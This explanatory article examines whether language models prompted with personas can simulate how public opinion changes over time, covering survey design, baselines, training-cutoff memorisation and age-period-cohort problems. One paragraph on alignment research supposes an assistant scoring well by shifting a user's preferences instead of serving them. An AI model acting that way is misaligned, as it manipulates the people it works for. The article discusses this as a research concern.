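# Can language models simulate how human opinions change over time?

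## What simulating opinion change means

Opinion surveys ask a sample of people the same questions to estimate what a whole population thinks. Good surveys are slow and expensive, and response rates have been falling for years. Since 2022, researchers have been trying a substitute called silicon sampling. They give a large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, a description of a person and ask it to answer a survey question as that person. Market research companies have begun to offer panels of these synthetic respondents.

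Most of this work concerns opinion at one date. But people often use surveys to learn how opinion changes, such as whether support for a policy is rising, whether the young will come to think like the old, or who changed their mind after a debate. Testing whether a simulated public answers correctly at one date can't show whether its opinions would change as a real public's do.

### From a persona to a simulated public

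The method goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model whose training text ended in 2019, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. For each real respondent, they wrote a short backstory, or persona, giving race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person talked about politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. The personas in *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are thinner. They open with "It is 2012" and add only demographic facts such as age, race, sex, education and income. A digital twin is a much richer persona, built from one real person's own answers or interview so that researchers can check its predictions against that person.

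Next, the researcher has to get an answer from the model. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backstory followed by an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded the probability it assigned to each candidate's name. With later chatbots, researchers more often ask the model to choose among the survey's options. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares asking for a single answer twenty times and counting the replies with asking once what percentage of a demographic group would choose each option.

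The choice of format affects the result. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested both formats on questions from the US General Social Survey. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different), single answers differed from the real public's by 0.056 to 0.090, depending on the model, and percentages by only 0.011 to 0.023. Probabilities read from the model's first word also often disagree with the answer the same model goes on to write (*Probable but Not Valid*, 2026). Studies of change therefore have to get answers from the model in the same way throughout, or a switch of method will look like a shift in opinion. They also have to keep the model fixed, since Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, got significantly different results from the same prompt over three months.

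Adding up the answers is simple in principle. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B.

The model estimates P(V | B), the chance that someone with backstory B votes a certain way. The real survey provides P(B), how common that backstory is in the population. Argyle and colleagues introduced weighting P(V | B) by P(B) because the people who write the internet's text are not a cross-section of voters. The weighting corrects for this mismatch as long as P(V | B) is right.

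Argyle and colleagues call the necessary condition algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which a model given a person's background reproduces the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances found in the matching human group. Madden (2025) stresses in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* that this requires more than correct totals or plausible-sounding text. Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria: readers should be unable to tell the generated text from human text, they should be able to infer the background from it, the text should follow naturally from that background, and the relationships among attitudes, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. None of these criteria refers to change over time.

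Later tests at single dates found that simulated answers varied too little and misrepresented subgroups. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real Europeans. The variance explained by the persona was 0.617 of human variance in one model and 0.468 in another, compared with 0.192 among the people themselves. Chen and colleagues report that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated version. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) finds that models overstate how common the leading opinion is within each subgroup.

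### Why a match at one date is not enough

Argyle and colleagues simulated three elections, so their figures can be used to check roughly how well the simulation matches changes between elections, as well as the vote in each one. The numbers below are the average probability of a Republican vote, counting only the two main parties.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.391 | 0.432 | 0.472 |
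| ANES respondents | 0.404 | 0.477 | 0.412 |
| Error | −0.013 | −0.045 | +0.060 |

These levels are close, especially for a model from 2020. Between 2012 and 2016, the simulated vote also moved in the same direction as the real one, but by 4.1 points instead of 7.3. From 2016 to 2020, however, the Republican share fell by 6.5 points among ANES respondents and rose by 4.0 in GPT-3's simulation. GPT-3's estimate of the change was therefore off by 10.5 points, which is more than its error in either year's level and more than the real change.

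One pair of elections with one old model proves little, especially since 2020 lay beyond GPT-3's training text and that year's personas lacked the flag and state items. But in any simulation, the error in a simulated change equals the error at the later date minus the error at the earlier one. Errors of the same size and sign cancel, so a simulation that is always ten points too liberal could follow a trend perfectly, while errors of opposite sign add up, as they did here. The correlation between the simulated votes and the respondents' own votes would not have revealed this problem. It rose from 0.90 in 2012 to 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020, the year when the simulated change went in the wrong direction.

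A correct trend can also come from the wrong place. Researchers usually draw new personas from each year's survey, so the mix of personas changes along with the real population. Splitting the formula above into two parts makes this visible:

P₂(V) − P₁(V) = Σ [P₂(V | B) − P₁(V | B)] × P₂(B) + Σ P₁(V | B) × [P₂(B) − P₁(B)]

The left-hand sum is the change in opinion among people of the same description. The right-hand sum is the change in the share of the population that fits each description, which the simulation takes directly from the survey. For example, if the persona includes party and the new sample has more Republicans, the simulated Republican vote will go up even if the model has no information about what year it is.

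Models that rely too heavily on the persona make this worse. If the description almost determines the answer, the answer can hardly change unless the description does. Real people change their minds even when their party, job and postcode stay the same. In Suchecki and Florès's European data, the persona leaves roughly four fifths of the variation between people unexplained. Some of that variation is noise, but some presumably comes from people changing their minds.

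### Five targets

"Simulating opinion change" can mean at least five things. The table puts them in rough order of difficulty.

| Target | What the simulation has to reproduce | Study that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | The shift in a population's average or percentage between two dates | Repeated cross-section, or panel |
| Replacement versus changed minds | How much of the net change comes from new generations and how much from people revising their views | Repeated cross-section with birth years, for groups; panel, for individuals |
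| Gross change | How many people switch in each direction, and which people | Panel |
| Treatment effect | The difference a message makes to average answers | Randomised experiment |
| Path | A sequence of answers over many steps, reversals included | Panel with many waves, or experiment with many rounds |

A repeated cross-section asks the same questions of a new sample each time, as a tracking poll does in an election campaign. A panel interviews the same people repeatedly, and each round of interviews is called a wave. Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, note that cross-sections are good at detecting shifts in a whole society and can capture new members of the population better than panels. However, they cannot track how individuals change. For example, Americans' views on same-sex marriage shifted dramatically, but polls of new samples alone cannot show how much of the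 shift came from younger supporters replacing older opponents who died, and how much came from opponents changing their minds. Sorting respondents by birth year helps, but the effects of age, period and cohort are then hard to separate.

Suppose a survey asks the same 1,000 people about a policy twice, and 500 support it in wave 1 and 520 in wave 2. Perhaps 20 opponents became supporters and nobody else switched, or perhaps 120 opponents became supporters while 100 supporters became opponents. Net change is +20 in both cases, but gross change, the number of people who switched, is 20 in the first case and 220 in the second. With the same totals, it could be as high as 980. A simulation can match 50% and 52% exactly and still be wrong about how many people switched, in which direction, and who they were.

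The encyclopedia entry *Panel Studies* traces this distinction to Stuart Rice, who interviewed Dartmouth College students repeatedly during the 1924 presidential campaign and counted the two kinds of change separately. Hillygus and Snell give a modern example. About 5% of voters are undecided at any moment in a US campaign, but panels show that they are not always the same people. A simulation that kept the same voters undecided throughout would match the undecided share in every poll but miss individual voters becoming undecided or making up their minds.

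Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, point out that panels also measure net change more precisely than separate samples do. If the 1,000 people are a random sample, the standard error on that two-point rise is about 0.4 points in the quiet case and 1.5 in the busy one. With two separate samples of 1,000 it is about 2.2 points, too large to distinguish the rise from sampling noise. Generating more synthetic respondents does not help, because the uncertainty comes from the human benchmark. It may even mislead, since Madden warns that repeated draws from a model cluster too tightly, so a large silicon sample can give a very narrow range around a wrong number.

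Counting switches is difficult because people answer inconsistently even when their opinions have not changed. Hillygus and Snell recount a reanalysis of early ANES panels that traced much of the apparent instability in voters' preferences to unreliable questions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) shows that simulated panels can also register opinion change where there is none.

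Treatment effects are a little hard to place in the ordering. An average effect is easier to simulate than gross change in that it is a single number, which a simulation could get right without identifying which individuals changed their opinions. But it is also harder, because it compares what happens when people see the message with what happens when they don't, and no survey of what actually happened contains both. Random assignment supplies the comparison. For a path, the simulation has to get each step right starting from its own previous output, so small errors can accumulate.

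Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want, are particularly interested in treatment effects and paths. Many alignment methods learn from human judgements and assume that the preferences behind them are fixed. Someone who talks to an assistant every day for a year may come to want different things, partly because of the assistant, and a system could then score well by changing the person instead of serving them. Dynamic-reward Markov decision processes (DR-MDPs) describe that situation mathematically, but testing a remedy requires people whose preferences change. Experiments on real users would take months and deliberately change what those users want. Simulated people might avoid these problems, and *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) already lists data for developing AI systems among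 the uses of simulated human subjects. The idea depends on simulated preferences changing for roughly the same reasons as real ones.

### The no-change baseline

Opinions are mostly stable over short periods, so a simulation can look accurate without predicting any change. Comparing it with a no-change baseline, which repeats each person's or each question's earlier answer, reveals this problem. In the example above, the baseline predicts 500 supporters in wave 2 and misses by two percentage points. It gets 980 of the 1,000 individuals right in the quiet case and 780 in the busy one. A simulation that predicted 75% of individual answers correctly might seem accurate, but it would do worse than the baseline in both cases.

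The baseline also shows that a simulation can match the net change exactly and still predict individuals poorly. A simulation that moved 20 randomly chosen opponents to support would hit 52% exactly, but in the busy case it would get about 770 people right on average, ten fewer than the baseline. The baseline, however, is wrong about everyone who switched. A fair test therefore reports accuracy among the switchers separately, along with how many stable people the simulation wrongly moved.

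Chen and colleagues make the general case for such baselines, though they studied opinion at only one date. They compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people of the same demographics. On the General Social Survey, the best model got 58.9% of individual answers right, a score that would be hard to interpret without knowing that the table did equally well. On the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, every model scored at least 11 points below the table.

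Studies of change do not always include a baseline that repeats each person's earlier answer. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate 100 members of a UK panel across fifteen waves, giving each simulated person a growing memory of life events. They measure how closely the population's mix of answer-to-answer transitions between neighbouring waves matches the human one. Their method beats eight alternatives, but none of the eight is this baseline. The baseline would have information that the simulation lacks, because their setup keeps the target questions out of the model's memory. The comparison would still be useful for showing whether fifteen waves of life events tell us more than one old answer does. A task in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) allows a more direct comparison,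 because the model predicts how a member of a US panel answered in 2019 given that person's answers to the same question in earlier waves going back to 1986.

### Training cutoffs and memorised surveys

Language models learn from text collected up to a training cutoff, so they contain little or no information about what came later. That text may include the results of surveys done before the cutoff, in published tables, news stories or academic papers. A model that reproduces a twenty-year trend might be simulating people or repeating published results. Outsiders usually cannot check, because companies do not disclose their training data. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* uses a 2022 survey to test a model with an October 2023 cutoff, and acknowledges that the training data may include summaries of the results.

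Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured the problem in finance. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer. They measured recall as the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". Recall was well above zero for years inside the training period and fell almost to zero in the year after the December 2023 cutoff. For the day after Kodak announced a large government loan in July 2020, a move the press covered heavily, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. The model's forecasts from news headlines were also more accurate where recall was stronger, but not for dates after the cutoff.

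The effect may differ in size for surveys, because survey percentages get less coverage than share prices and a percentage is harder to remember than the direction of a price change. But researchers can still use the same procedure, which is to ask the model for a given year's result without a persona. If that answer is as accurate as the simulated sample, the personas have contributed nothing.

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), by contrast, all the queries came after the survey was public. The paper argues that memorisation would produce nearly exact figures for each country. That criterion alone would miss figures that a model had only partly memorised, but the study also removes and alters parts of the prompt to see what the predictions depend on.

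Putting a date in the persona does not remove later knowledge either. When Ma and colleagues told three models that it was 2012, the simulated Americans showed links between social class and musical taste that no longer existed among the real respondents of 2012.

Testing only on surveys conducted after the training cutoff ensures that the model hasn't memorized the results, but it makes failures harder to interpret. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) uses the term "temporal displacement" for the gap between the period a model's training data covers and the time someone uses the model. If a simulation misses a shift in opinion that happened in that gap, the model may be poor at predicting how people respond to events, or its training data may not include the events. Researchers can add news articles to the prompt, as Anthis and colleagues suggest, or let the model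 search the web, though a search may well return the poll the model is supposed to predict.

The most informative design uses surveys from years before and after the model's training cutoff. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses yearly surveys of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025, and includes GPT-3.5-turbo because that model's training data end in 2021. A close fit up to 2021 and a worse fit afterwards would suggest that the model had memorized earlier results, lacked later news, or both. If the simulated answers hardly differ from year to year, the model is not tracking change before or after the cutoff, and the previous year's survey would have predicted opinion just as well.

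## Tracking public opinion across repeated surveys

The US General Social Survey (GSS) has measured Americans' views since 1972, but 60% of its questions appear in only one year and another 17% in only two. One version of its question on same-sex marriage, for example, ran only from 2006 to 2018, too late to show when support began to rise. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model to fill such gaps. Their data cover 68,846 respondents, 3,699 questions and 33 survey years between 1972 and 2021.

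Kim and Lee train their model on the survey's own answers and use a language model only to represent the wording of the questions. They do not prompt their model to play a persona, and it never writes an answer. Its successes are therefore evidence about what old survey answers can reveal, not about whether a chatbot can role-play the public of 1985.

### How the model works

Kim and Lee first code every answer as 1 ("strongly agree" or "agree") or 0 (neutral or any disagreement). This makes the task easier but hides any shift from "agree" to "strongly agree".

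The model then represents the question, the respondent and the year each as a list of 50 numbers, called an embedding. For the question embedding, Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, turns the question's text into 4,096 numbers, which a trainable layer compresses to 50. Alpaca does not change during training.

The respondent embedding starts as 50 random numbers, not as output from Alpaca, and training adjusts them until they help predict the person's answers. People who answer alike end up with similar numbers. Kim and Lee keep political ideology and party but leave out age, sex, race and other demographic facts, which made little difference to accuracy. Each survey year has its own period embedding, which also starts out random and is the same for everyone who took part that year.

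The model joins the three lists into one list of 150 numbers, x₀, and passes it through three cross layers. Each layer l computes

xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and training sets the weights Wₗ and bₗ. The multiplication by x₀ lets features of the question, the person and the year act together. Kim and Lee's example is a vaccine mandate. Conservatives may answer such a question differently during a pandemic, and to represent that the model needs the product of "about vaccines", "conservative" and "pandemic year". A model that simply added up three separate effects would miss it. Three cross layers allow products of up to four numbers. Three ordinary neural network layers then turn the result into a probability that the person agrees. To estimate public opinion, Kim and Lee average these probabilities with the survey's weights and correct a bias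 that arises when nearly everyone agrees or disagrees.

The model is tested on three tasks. For each task, the data is split into ten roughly equal parts, and the model predicts each part after training on the other nine.

| Task | What they hide | AUC | Predicted percentages within 3 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | Scattered answers by individuals | 0.868 | 74.0% | 91.9% |
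| Retrodiction | All answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Unasked questions | All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 10.8% | 17.5% |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no" answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns cover whole populations, where the correlation between predicted and real percentages was above 0.98 for imputation and retrodiction, and 0.68 for unasked questions.

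A language model is hardly necessary for imputation. Matrix factorization, a standard method that finds patterns in the table of answers without using the wording of the questions, reached an AUC of 0.856. The language model had a larger advantage in retrodiction, with an AUC of 0.862 against 0.807. For unasked questions, the model has only the wording to use, and its estimates were within five points only about one time in six, so they are not much use for following a trend.

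Retrodiction is the task that concerns change, and Kim and Lee divide it by where the missing year falls. In interpolation, the survey asked the question both before and after that year, and the average error was 3.4 percentage points. In backcasting, the missing year comes before all the available ones, and the error was 4.6 points. In forecasting, it comes after them all, and the error was 4.9 points. At the individual level, the AUCs were 0.868, 0.842 and 0.852, respectively. Accuracy fell surprisingly little as the missing year got further from the available ones. When the nearest available year was at least eight years away, the rank correlation between predicted and real percentages was still 0.96 or 0.97 in all three cases.

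### Where the predicted change comes from

Suppose the GSS asked people in 1991 about abortion and school prayer but not about same-sex marriage. Training places each 1991 respondent near others who gave similar answers, including some from 2006 or later who were asked about same-sex marriage. The model then predicts that the 1991 respondents would have answered that question much as these later respondents did. If fewer people in 1991 than later held the views that usually go with support for same-sex marriage, the model predicts lower support for that year.

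This kind of change falls under the right-hand sum in the two-part formula given earlier, the shift in how many people fit each description. Here, the description is a person's answers to other questions. The model can capture the left-hand sum, a change of opinion among people whose other answers are the same, only through the period embedding.

Kim and Lee measured how much each embedding matters by shuffling it at random and leaving the other two alone. The intact model had an AUC of 0.857 in this test. Shuffling the question embeddings cut the AUC to 0.509, close to guessing, and shuffling the respondent embeddings cut it to 0.720. Shuffling the year embeddings cut it only to 0.849.

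The model may account for time in ways this test doesn't detect. Each person was surveyed in only one year, so the respondent embeddings can capture much of what was distinctive about that year. AUC is also calculated across all questions together, so it mainly depends on how well the model predicts which questions most people say yes to and which people tend to say yes. A five-point shift over a decade would barely affect it. Still, the test gives no sign that the model has learned much about how people with otherwise similar views change their minds.

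The model can therefore "forecast" only in a narrow sense. To estimate 2010 attitudes on a question last asked in 1990, it needs answers to other questions from people surveyed in 2010. For a survey that has not happened yet, it would have no respondents and no trained period embedding.

Related questions help the model predict answers to a hidden question. When Kim and Lee hid whole topic modules instead of single questions, the average error rose from 3.8 to 5.3 points. For same-sex marriage, they also removed the 50 questions most strongly correlated with it, and accuracy barely fell. But the GSS has a second version of the marriage question that differs mainly in the word "should". It is not among the 50, presumably because no one answered both versions, so the model could still learn from an almost identical question in other years. Predicted support is 9.4 points lower for the "should"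 version, a gap that anyone who combined the two versions into a single series could mistake for a change in opinion.

Memorised results are less of a concern than with a chatbot. Alpaca receives only the question text, which is the same for every year, and the period embeddings start out random, so the language model has little opportunity to reproduce memorised percentages for particular years. Retrodiction was also no worse for 2021, whose answers came too late to be in Alpaca's training text, although a single year is weak evidence.

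For years when the GSS didn't ask a question, there are no known answers to hide and test against, so Kim and Lee compared the model's predictions with polls from the Roper Center, an archive of American opinion surveys. Across 624 matched cases, the predictions differed from the polls by 12.0 points on average, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The real GSS results were only slightly closer to the archive's polls. In 579 cases where both had asked the question in the same year, they differed by 11.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.82.

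An 11-point gap between two surveys is larger than many of the changes a researcher would want to find. Loose matching of questions probably accounts for some of the gap. To match questions, Kim and Lee asked another language model whether agreeing with one would generally imply agreeing with the other. Two questions can meet that condition without having the same meaning.

The individual series are more informative. The model's estimates for same-sex marriage follow the gradual rise in support that other pollsters recorded from 1992 onwards, even though the GSS did not ask that version of the question until 2006. Its curve for confidence in Congress, based on only four GSS years, follows the broad decline in the Roper polls. The GSS stopped asking about busing children to integrate schools in 1996, and the model's prediction for 2019 came close to the figure Gallup found when it asked again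 that year. This last example is weaker evidence because the model had predicted little change, so repeating the 1996 answer might have worked about as well.

### High correlations can hide wrong trends

The correlation above 0.98 is calculated across 8,858 percentages from 1,317 questions, and the share of people who agree varies enormously from question to question. A predictor that gets each question's usual level right will therefore score very well even if it gets every trend wrong, so the correlation doesn't establish that the model reproduces trends.

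Take two questions with 90% and 10% support, and suppose support for each rises by five points.

| | Question A | Question B | Pooled correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real opinion | 90% → 95% | 10% → 15% | | |
| Prediction with no change | 90% → 90% | 10% → 10% | 0.998 | 2.5 points |
| Prediction in the wrong direction | 90% → 85% | 10% → 5% | 0.992 | 5.0 points |

Both bad predictors have a pooled correlation above 0.99. The one whose predictions never change over time also has a smaller average error than Kim and Lee's model (3.8 points). These two statistics therefore cannot show whether their model fails on trends.

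A better statistic compares predicted and real values within one question across its years:

r = Σ (yₜ − ȳ)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ (yₜ − ȳ)² × Σ (pₜ − p̄)²]

Here yₜ is the real percentage in year t, pₜ is the predicted one, and ȳ and p̄ are their averages over the years. In the example, r is −1 for the prediction in the wrong direction and undefined for the one that never changes. Kim and Lee define this within-question measure in their appendix, but their main results are pooled correlations. With only two years, r can only be +1 or −1, and it ignores the size of a change, so it works best on long series and alongside the error in the predicted change.

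Kim and Lee compare their model with simple trend lines. For each question, they fit a curve to the percentages from the available years and use it to estimate the percentage for the missing year. This requires no language model and no data on individuals. The table shows the average error in percentage points for their model and for a logistic trend line, which cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

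| Cases | Trained model | Trend line |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Two other years available | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Nearest available year at least three years away | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Questions with unusually volatile answers | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| One other year available | 5.1 | – |

Overall, the trend line is slightly more accurate than the model. The model does better where data are sparse or distant, which is where survey researchers most need help. Kim and Lee claim that the model also does better on volatile questions, but they base this on a tiny difference in rank correlation, and the trend line's average error is smaller.

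When data from only one other year are available, no one can fit a trend line, so the natural comparison is with a baseline that assumes no change. In these cases, Kim and Lee compare their model only with matrix factorization, which was off by 21.5 points. Their model's error of 5.1 points is much smaller, but it doesn't show that the model predicted any change correctly.

### Asking chatbots about different years

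A prompted model has no such survey answers, so its output for a given year must come from the prompt or its training text. Researchers have tried putting dates in the prompts of simulated panel members, and training models only on old texts. In the tests below, researchers simply asked general-purpose models for a series of results and compared them with real surveys.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* uses cybersecurity surveys from the SANS Institute, a training organisation, for every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020. The surveys cover topics such as tools, staffing and automation. For each year, the study prompted seven models to give the answers of a population of security staff, reflecting practice at the time, and ran each model ten times.

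The distributions of real survey answers shifted over time while the simulated ones remained largely stable, and no model came close to the human results in any year. Each model gave nearly the same distributions in all ten runs, so random variation doesn't explain the mismatch.

Most of the study's numerical evidence is the distance between simulated and real answers in each year, which measures tracking only indirectly. Suppose the share of teams using some tool rises from 40% to 50%. A simulation that stays at 45% and one that rises from 45% to 55% are both five points off in each year, but only the second gets the trend right. The conclusion that simulated opinions stay flat therefore depends on the study's observation that the simulated answers barely moved, and the study doesn't report how much they moved on particular questions.

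The fit was poor for years before the models' training cutoffs and not visibly worse for years after them, including for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose cutoff was in 2021. This is evidence against memorisation. Missing news can't fully explain the poor fit, because the models also failed to follow changes between 2017 and 2019, which their training data covered.

In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared near-daily predictions from nine model configurations with five polls of how many voters viewed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump favourably from July to October 2024. They asked each model directly for percentages, without using personas.

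All nine models overstated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo predicted well above 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller and went in both directions.

Many models gave identical answers about Harris for days at a time before changing them, and GPT-4o never changed its answer about Trump. Some models with web access changed their answers almost daily, but this did not make them consistently more accurate.

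Two features of the design make it hard to say how badly the models tracked opinion. One is the prompt, which asked how voters would answer an exit poll after the election. A good forecast of a fixed future event need not follow every monthly poll, so some stability is reasonable. The other is the benchmark, which combined five polls from different organisations, some sampling all adults and others registered or likely voters. On Trump, the models' estimates were below Quinnipiac's poll but above an ABC News and Ipsos poll from the same five days in August. Differences between pollsters could easily be larger than a real change of a few points. The large errors on Harris are much harder to explain this way.

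Parikh and colleagues do not separate their results by training cutoff. They suggest the models did worse on Harris because their training data contained much less about her public standing than about Trump's. If so, the models were weakest on the candidate for whom new information mattered most.

The largest real change in these tests was in behaviour rather than opinion. In the Korea Media Panel Survey, which asks people what media and digital services they use, the share who had used generative AI rose from 13.7% in 2024 to 31.6% in 2025. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, simulated both years with about 8,000 detailed fictional personas and two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE. The simulated percentages below are calculated from the errors they report. The survey asks about the second item, watching short videos, only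 among people who use video streaming services.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, survey | 13.7% | 31.6% | +17.9 |
| Generative AI, Gemini | 39.9% | 36.9% | −3.0 |
| Generative AI, EXAONE | 37.1% | 43.3% | +6.2 |
| Short videos, survey | 69.6% | 86.5% | +16.9 |
| Short videos, Gemini | 29.6% | 17.1% | −12.5 |
| Short videos, EXAONE | 57.1% | 32.0% | −25.1 |

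Neither model reproduced the jump in AI use. Gemini's figure fell slightly, and EXAONE's rose about a third as much as the real figure. For short videos, both models' figures moved far in the wrong direction.

The models' figures for AI use in 2024 were already above the real level for 2025, so they did not lag behind events in the usual sense. Kim and Cho generated both simulated panels in 2026, and the prompts they describe name no survey year, so the models had little to indicate that they should answer as people would have in 2024. The personas' life stories, which another language model wrote shortly before the study, may also reflect more recent habits. Or the models may tend to overstate how widely people use a much-discussed technology. The study provides no way to distinguish between these explanations.

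Gemini's training data end in January 2025, after the 2024 survey but before the 2025 one. Yet its error on AI use was 26.2 points for 2024 and only 5.3 for 2025. The error fell because real use rose towards Gemini's answer, which had hardly changed, so the smaller error is not evidence that Gemini predicted the spread of AI after its cutoff. EXAONE's cutoff is not public.

Part of the simulated change came from the questionnaire. The simulated panel answered 36 questions for 2024 and only 12 for 2025, and these models are very sensitive to such details. The survey's item on short videos calls them an "OTT" service, a term that Koreans associate with subscription services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho replaced it with the names of the main short-video platforms, Gemini's figure for that item rose from 31.6% to 76.8%. Putting the questions in random order raised Gemini's figure for AI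 use by 5.8 points, about as much as EXAONE's entire apparent increase between the two years. Any study of change with prompted models therefore has to keep both the questionnaire and the model fixed.

Even in a year of such rapid change, assuming no change predicted the 2025 results much more accurately than either model did. Across groups defined by sex and age, and averaged over eight kinds of media use, the no-change prediction was off by 6.7 points, compared with 20.2 for Gemini and 17.3 for EXAONE. Kim and Cho then used the models' 2024 errors to correct the 2025 simulation. This reduced the errors only to 12.0 points for Gemini and 13.1 for EXAONE, because the models' errors had changed between the two years.

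## Age groups, generations and past eras

In 2006, Americans in their forties were the most Republican age group. This could be an age effect, if people turn Republican in middle age and drift back later. It could also be a cohort effect, if those who came of age under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan formed a lasting attachment to the party. Gelman (2008) uses this example in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* and adds a third possibility, a period effect, in which the party was unusually unpopular that year among people of all ages.

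If people in their forties are the most Republican group because of their age, the next people to reach their forties will be just as Republican, but if the cause is their birth cohort, the most Republican group will be in its fifties ten years later.

### Why survey data cannot separate the effects

A person's age equals the survey year minus the year of birth, so any two of these determine the third. Suppose two surveys find the following support for a policy.

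| | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 50% | 60% |
| Aged 50 | 40% | 50% |

One explanation is that only birth year matters, and people born each year are half a point more supportive than those born the year before. Support is then 40% among people born in 1950, 50% among those born in 1970 and 60% among those born in 1990, and nobody changes their mind. Another explanation is that birth year has no effect, but people become half a point less supportive with each year of age, while events raise everyone's support by half a point a year. For people born in 1970, the two effects cancel, so their support stays at 50%. Both explanations fit all four numbers exactly.

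More data would not help. Say that support changes by α points per year of age, β points per calendar year and γ points per birth year. Then

α × age + β × year + γ × (year − age) = (α − γ) × age + (β + γ) × year

The survey can determine only α − γ and β + γ. Adding any number to α and γ and subtracting it from β therefore gives a different explanation with the same predictions. Interviewing the same people again shows whether individuals changed their minds, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of ageing from those of events, because everyone gets a year older each year.

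Gelman proposes using outside knowledge, because some combinations of trends fit the data but make little political sense. One example is a steady national trend towards the Democrats that is exactly cancelled by each new cohort being more Republican than the last.

*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (Luo and Hodges, 2019) instead follows the sociologist Norman Ryder in defining a cohort effect as one that occurs only if social change affects people of different ages differently. Researchers can estimate this from a survey. But in the table above, support rose by ten points at both ages, so the method would find no cohort effect, even though an explanation based entirely on generations fits the data. The method is useful, but it can't be used to determine which of the two explanations is true.

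### What replacement requires of a simulation

Suppose a policy has 30% support among the oldest 15% of a population, and these people die and are replaced by an equal number of young people, 70% of whom support it. Total support rises by 0.15 × (70 − 30) = 6 points, though nobody has changed their mind. If half of the other 85% support the policy throughout, the total goes from 47% to 53%.

A simulation can take the size of each generation from a census, but the language model has to supply the opinions. It must correctly estimate how opinions differ between the people leaving the population and the people entering it. The table shows the effect of errors in that difference when support among the other 85% of people stays at 50%.

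| | Support among those leaving | Support among those arriving | Total support | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 30% | 70% | 47% → 53% | +6 |
| Gap too small | 45% | 55% | 49.25% → 50.75% | +1.5 |
| Gap too large | 10% | 90% | 44% → 56% | +12 |
| Gap reversed | 70% | 30% | 53% → 47% | −6 |

The simulation whose gap is too small comes within 2.25 points of the real total at both dates, but it shows only a quarter of the change.

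Models can make all of these errors. If they exaggerate differences between generations, as they exaggerated political differences in the tests by Chen and colleagues, simulated opinion will change too fast as younger generations replace older ones.

Models may also attribute the differences to the wrong groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated answers to four World Values Survey questions for up to 687 groups, defined by country, survey wave, age and other characteristics. The typical group's simulated answers were fairly close to the real ones, with a median score of 0.83 out of 1. But the simulated differences between groups barely matched the real differences, with a median correlation of only about 0.06. Even models that produced enough variation between groups rarely assigned it to the right ones. These results cover all demographic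 differences together, so they don't show how well the models handled age in particular.

A simulation that gets the gap between age groups right can still fail if it treats a difference between generations as an effect of ageing. The newcomers would still add six points to total support, but everyone else would become less supportive as they got older. If the age structure were stable, these effects would cancel out and total support would stay at 47%.

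The persona's wording can cause this mistake. If a persona is described as "aged 70" with no year, the model has to infer the birth year. Using that persona for both 2000 and 2020 will produce roughly the same answers, even though a 70-year-old was born in 1930 in the first case and in 1950 in the second. Such a simulation contains only age effects, so it can't show generational replacement.

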